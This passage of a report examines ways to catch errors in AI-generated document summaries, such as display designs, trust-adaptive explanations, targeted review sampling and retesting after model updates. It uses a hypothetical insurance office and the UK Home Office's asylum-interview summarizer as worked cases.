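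The case against a summary might be a note that page 31 gives a higher repair estimate than page 4. A note this specific gives the handler something to look up. But if the model must object to every summary, most objections will be to sound summaries, and handlers may learn to skip the objections.

### Two or more summaries

Showing readers alternative summaries lets them see variation that a single summary hides. It also gives them more to read, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that two passages may help readers while a third may not. The advice below is inferred from studies of questions and answers, so an office should test it on its own staff.

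Showing readers two complete summaries makes sense when the document is short, the decision is important and the summaries differ about the main point. Suppose one summary of a letter treats it as a new claim and the other as a complaint about an old one. Marking single words would hide that the summaries disagree about the whole letter, so the handler should see both and then the letter itself.

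When the summaries mostly agree, it is better to show one and mark only the claims that differ. For example, if one summary of a letter dates a leak to 3 March and another dates it to 13 March, the display can show both dates beside the letter's sentence about the leak. It should also list important points that appear in only one summary.

Marking the claims that differ between runs can still mislead readers. In the hypothetical case used earlier to test agreement, a summary with 20 claims would have, on average, about five marked claims, only one of them wrong, and almost one wrong claim left unmarked. The display should therefore describe unmarked claims as "the same in every run", never as "verified".

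The display should show each distinct version once, without a count. A handler who sees that four of five runs gave 3 March may accept that date, although all four could repeat the same misreading. The choice of date should be based on the letter itself. If the program cannot find the relevant sentence, it can leave the date out of the summary and refer the handler to the letter.

### Displays that adapt to trust

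A display could also change with the reader's trust, adding reasons to doubt the summary when she trusts the tool a lot and reasons to accept it when she trusts the tool little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this approach with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

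Doctors' trust strongly affected whether they accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version showed an explanation supporting the AI's advice if trust was below 5, and reasons the advice might be wrong if trust was above 8. Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of two rates, the share of wrong advice people switched to and the share of right advice they refused, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. The 38% is therefore the best result in a selected set of cases, not a 38% reduction in errors overall.

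Showing the same explanations every time was less effective, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. Telling them the AI was "thinking" did not help when their trust was low.

The method also worked with a real model, Llama 3.1. At moments of low or high trust, inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, and the accuracy of final decisions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. The software ran the model ten times and took reasons for doubt from runs that reached a different answer. If all ten runs agreed, it had no reasons to show, so a reader with high trust would get no warning about an error the model made every time.

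An office would struggle to copy this because participants learned the right answer after every problem and reported their trust each time, whereas a handler gets little feedback and would soon tire of being asked. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's recent interactions, but their best estimates matched reported trust only moderately and were poor at identifying very high or low trust.

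High trust is also sometimes justified. A handler who rates the summarizer 9 out of 10 for letters is about right, and showing her reasons for doubt would waste her time. The office already knows what type of document she has opened, so adapting the display to the document type would be easier. It could add a counter-argument or a short pause to summaries of surveyors' reports and leave summaries of letters unchanged.

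### General and specific warnings

The easiest thing to show readers is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods reviewed. In one study, medical students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning.

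*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general warning. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was either unchanged, accompanied by a disclaimer, highlighted where the wording was uncertain, or written so that they had to work out the answer themselves. The changes tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the logic questions. These participants had already thought about the question before seeing the advice, unlike a handler who reads the summary first.

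The same disclaimer on every summary cannot help a reader tell good ones from bad ones. At most it lowers her trust in all of them. A warning about a known weak area, such as "Long documents: figures often missing", can be limited to the summaries it applies to. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach more promising, citing a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. They add that the evidence is limited and that none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content.

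The office's figures show why the detail matters. Suppose a general disclaimer persuades handlers to read a random tenth of all documents, 80 short and 20 long. This takes 14 hours and finds about 8 of the month's 76 faulty summaries. If a warning named only long documents, handlers would spend the same 14 hours reading 28 of them, at half an hour each, and would also find about 8 faulty summaries.

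A warning about missing figures could help a handler find many more faulty summaries, because each check is shorter. Suppose missing figures account for half of the faults in long documents and checking for them takes five minutes per document. In 14 hours, a handler could check 168 long documents and find about 25 faulty summaries. But if the error map is wrong and missing figures account for only 5% of those faults, she would find two or three, fewer than with the general disclaimer. The office should base each warning on errors its checkers have counted, and review the warnings whenever the model changes.

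Specific warnings can also make summaries without one look safe. Letters would have no warning, yet 2% of their summaries are faulty. A short label showing the measured rate would give handlers a more accurate impression than no label.

### Matching displays to errors

| Display | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Fabrications, and distortions that the passage contradicts | Omissions, unless the search also covers a list of required points |
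| Full text | Any departure from the source, if the reader finds the right place | Errors in the source itself |
| Explanation or reasoning trace | Visible contradictions and faulty steps | Errors that the model justifies convincingly |
| Arguments for and against | Errors to which the model can find a specific objection | Errors the model does not recognise |
| Measured confidence score | None directly, but it shows which kinds of document have high error rates | Which summary of that kind is faulty |
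| Hedges or shaded words | Some errors about which the model is uncertain | Confident errors |
| Marks for matching text | Invented or altered names, figures and quotations | Omissions, and source wording used misleadingly |
| Two summaries or marked differences | Errors and omissions that vary between runs | Errors and omissions that every run shares |
| Display that adapts to trust | Whatever the added explanation exposes | Errors that the explanation misses |
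| General warning | None in particular | Which summaries are faulty |
| Specific warning | Errors of the kind it names | Errors missing from the error map |

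## How to decide which summaries people should check

Someone has to open the source documents to find most errors, whatever the office shows beside a summary, and an office that bought a summarizer to save time will not open them all. It should check the summaries for which the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greatest. It should also check a small random sample of the rest to notice if the tool changes.

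Suppose the insurance office's reviewers can check 200 of the month's 1,000 summaries, and catch 80% of the faulty ones they check. If they choose at random, they will find about 12 of the 76 faulty summaries. If they check the summaries of all 200 long documents instead, they will find 48.

| How reviewers spend 200 checks | Faulty summaries found | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 28 |
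| All on long documents | 48 | 100 |
| 180 on long documents, 20 on short ones | 43 or 44 | 91 |

Checking time matters because a long document takes ten times as long to check as a short one. Reviewers find 0.48 faults an hour in long documents and 0.32 in short ones, so long documents are still the better choice, but their advantage is much smaller per hour than per check. With only 28 hours, reviewers who checked only long documents would find about 13 faults, barely more than if they chose documents at random. An office that is short of time should therefore choose which summaries to check by multiplying the chance of error by the harm and dividing by the time a check takes.

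The harm an error could do can then change the order in which people check summaries. A two-line letter that withdraws a claim takes a minute to check, and misreading it could do as much harm as misreading a medical file. Its summary belongs near the top of the list, even though the tool rarely gets letters wrong.

### Watching the documents that nobody checks

If every check goes to long documents, the error rate for letters could rise for months before anyone noticed. Moving 20 of the 200 checks to randomly chosen short documents means catching four or five fewer errors. If the limit is hours rather than the number of checks, the loss is almost zero, because 20 short documents take the same time to check as two long ones.

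Suppose an update raises the error rate for short documents from 2% to 10%. A sample of 20 would then contain at least one fault 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 33% at the old rate. Those figures make the sample look more informative than it is, because a single fault is no evidence of a change. The chance of exactly one is 27% at either rate. Two or more faults are much better evidence, since they turn up in 61% of samples at the new rate and 6% at the old one.

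A reviewer who finds one fault can check another 40 letters, which takes two hours. The office can also combine three months of samples. Sixty short documents would contain four or more faults 86% of the time at the new fault rate and 3% of the time at the old one.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of faults. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82% and 46% right.

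If the office's reviewers caught only 20% of faults, checking all 200 long documents would find 12, no more than random checks by reviewers who caught 80%. Rating an image differs from comparing two texts, so the effect on summaries could be much smaller. Still, choosing the right documents helps little if reviewers then accept the summaries without question.

Several methods can keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for them comes from cockpits, control rooms and clinics, not from people checking summaries. One method is to let trainees see the tool fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the system miss failures, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group became less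 complacent about the alarms and later overlooked fewer problems. They were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis, although such a small study could have missed a modest effect.

People seem to have learned a lesson specific to the failure they saw. If the same is true of summaries, handlers trained on summaries that omit exclusions may still accept wrong dates, so the training examples should include every common type of error the office's checkers have found.

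Teaching people about automation bias and making them responsible for results may also help. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of AI in hiring, reviews flight simulations in which people did better after learning about the bias and being encouraged to verify the system. People who were responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions also showed less bias. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two papers can both be right if training reduces the bias without removing it.

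In the flight simulations, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as single pilots, so a second reviewer who reads the same summary may add little. The second reviewer would probably be more useful if they read the source document first and did not know what the first reviewer had decided.

Planting errors in summaries makes most sense where real errors are rare. Someone reviewing long documents will see an error in three summaries out of ten, which should be enough to keep her looking, but a reviewer who checks 20 letters a month will see one only about every two and a half months. Adding two altered summaries to each batch of 20 would give her something to find, and telling her afterwards what she missed would give her feedback she otherwise lacks. The argument for planting errors is an inference from the flight simulation, in which people with steady automation missed more failures.

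The office can also use the catch rate for planted errors to correct its estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find 48 faults in 200 long documents, the measured error rate is 24%. Dividing that by a catch rate of 80% gives a corrected rate of 30%. The count of faults must exclude the planted errors.

Reviewers also need time free of other work, since people in the experiments became complacent when they had competing tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors at the end of a shift. Setting aside an hour in the morning is therefore probably better than checking summaries between phone calls.

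Rotation has less direct support. In the flight simulation, operators monitored better after taking back the automated task for a while. An office could try something similar by having reviewers occasionally write summaries themselves or switch between letters and medical files.

Finally, reviewers should read the source before the summary. The mammogram experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied whether the suggestion was right, not when the radiologists saw it. But it does show that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts even when they have access to the original.

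### The Home Office's asylum interview summaries

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarize interviews with people claiming asylum. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), asylum decision-makers who had the summaries in a 2024 pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%.

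Technical specialists read every summary before the pilot's decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the decision-makers saw only the summaries that passed this check. The 23 minutes also cover only the decision-makers' time, not the specialists'. Only 26 users answered a survey, and 23% of them, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout.

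The tool went live for caseworkers on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer that the arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* gave more figures in October. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, had spent six months obtaining ministerial answers and freedom of information replies. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth's (2026) *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* reports from those replies that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed, or that someone flagged, went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

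The failure rate is 22% at the first review, or 15% if only failures at the second review are counted. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% intervals are 17% to 28% and 11% to 20%. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group calling both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the pilot and the rollout judged summaries by different criteria. The pilot's specialists removed summaries with missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if reviewers found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for factual consistency. Illingworth found that reviewers also scored relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but that a low relevance score could not fail a summary.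 The newer figures may therefore understate omissions, but the rollout's reviewers may also have been stricter about other errors than the pilot's specialists were.

The Open Rights Group also objects that the 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the total. This estimate assumes one summary for each of roughly 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. The small share matters little for estimating the average, because precision depends on how many summaries people check. But if 15% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, that would be 10,500 summaries, and the specialists found at most 45 of them. A sample of 203 is also too small to show much about particular groups. If one language accounted for a tenth of the interviews, only about 20 of the checked summaries would involve it.

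Illingworth notes that the inbox for reporting problems received seven reports from users in four months. Even if the true failure rate were well below 15%, an office that waited for complaints would miss nearly all the errors.

The Home Office replies that people still make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a statement to WIRED in which a spokesperson described the tools as an aid to navigating records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Ministers also say that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

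Illingworth doubts that this fits with the time savings. The 23 minutes saved came out of time spent reviewing the transcript, so he thinks the savings exist only to the extent that the summary replaces that review. This doesn't quite follow, because people may read a transcript faster once they know the outline of the claim, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. However, the pilot relied on participants' reports, so it cannot distinguish faster reading from skipping.

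### Testing again after an update

Bot Mutiny also reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January. WIRED names GPT-4 as the model behind the asylum tools, while the Open Rights Group names GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the retirement affects the tools. If the Home Office has to change models, its 203 checks will be poor evidence about the replacement.

The insurance office can prepare for such a change by keeping a fixed test set, such as 100 long and 100 short documents with a list of the important claims in each. When the supplier changes the model or the office changes its instructions, someone runs the new version on the same documents and compares the results one by one.

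Suppose the old version summarizes 30 of the 100 long documents incorrectly and the new version summarizes 22 incorrectly. The new version fixed 14 summaries and introduced errors into 6 that had been correct. If the update made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The six new faults deserve attention even if the improvement is real. The affected documents may share a feature, such as scanned pages, and handlers who know where the old version failed will not be looking there. Some summaries will change from sound to faulty only because the output varies between runs. Running the old version twice on the same documents shows how often that happens.

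The test set needs some new documents each time. Otherwise staff may adjust the instructions until the summaries of familiar documents are good, without improving the rest. The office should also check more summaries of short documents in the month after an update, when their error rate is most likely to change.

### Recording corrections and asking the person described

A useful log of corrections records the kind of document, the type of error, the page, the model version and how the error was found. Recording how errors were found keeps the office from mistaking uneven checking for a difference in error rates. Reviewers who check 180 long documents and 20 short ones will log about 43 errors in the long documents and usually none in the short ones, partly because they checked more long ones. To estimate error rates, the office should use only the random samples and the kinds of document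 it checks in full, and leave out errors found through complaints or by chance.

A log also preserves what staff have learned after they leave. Electronic Immigration Network reports that 42% of asylum decision-makers left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. Inspectors found that the department often put productivity ahead of learning from outcomes.

The person a summary describes may notice errors that a reviewer would miss. For example, an asylum seeker who mentioned an arrest in her interview could notice if the summary left it out. According to Illingworth, claimants can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI.

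If people cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data, this may also breach data protection law, according to a legal opinion described in Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling.

The insurance office could send a policyholder the summary of her letter and ask what important information is missing. This is better than asking "Is this correct?", which encourages her to check only what is there. The office should include the letter, because a faulty summary can distort what she remembers. It should not treat silence as approval, since some people will not reply and others will not read the language well. Policyholders also stand to gain or lose from the outcome, so a reviewer needs to compare each proposed correction with the letter.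 If the summary matches the letter but the policyholder now says the letter was wrong, the office should record that as new information, not as a summary error.

### When checking cancels the time saved

Checking can use up all the time that summaries save. The Home Office pilot's saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript without a summary took about 72 minutes. If a separate reviewer needed that long to check a summary fully, checking 32% of summaries would cancel the saving.

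For one document, the calculation also has to include the errors that remain:

net saving = R − S − C − e(1 − d)H,

where R is the time to read the document, S the time to read the summary and C the time to check it. The chance of a fault is e, the share of faults that the check finds is d, and H is the later work that a missed fault causes.

For the office's long documents, R is 30 minutes and e is 30%. Suppose the summary takes 3 minutes to read, missing figures account for half of the faults, and a five-minute check finds 80% of the missing figures, or 40% of all faults. The table shows the net saving per document in minutes.

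| Check | A missed fault costs 120 minutes | A missed fault costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.0 | +9.0 |
| Five minutes, for missing figures | +0.4 | +11.2 |
| Full, 30 minutes | −10.2 | −6.6 |

A full check loses time in both columns. It always does when checking takes as long as reading the document and only one person uses the summary, because reading the summary then adds to that time. A full check can still save time if several people use the same summary. One check takes 30 minutes, far less than the 135 minutes that five handlers would save between them.

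If a missed fault takes up 120 minutes, the office gains almost nothing from summarizing long documents for one reader, even with the short check, so handlers should still read those documents themselves. The formula slightly favours reading because it assumes that a handler who reads the whole document makes no mistakes.

Time saved in a pilot may also not speed up the whole process. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Open Rights Group's analysis found the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes, so we can't conclude from them that the tool slowed anyone down.

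Minutes are also a poor measure of harm in asylum cases, where an error could help send someone back to danger. That is a strong reason to compare every summary with its transcript, even if checking uses up all the time the tool saves. If it does, the Home Office would need another reason to use the tool, such as helping caseworkers refresh their memory of a case they have already read.
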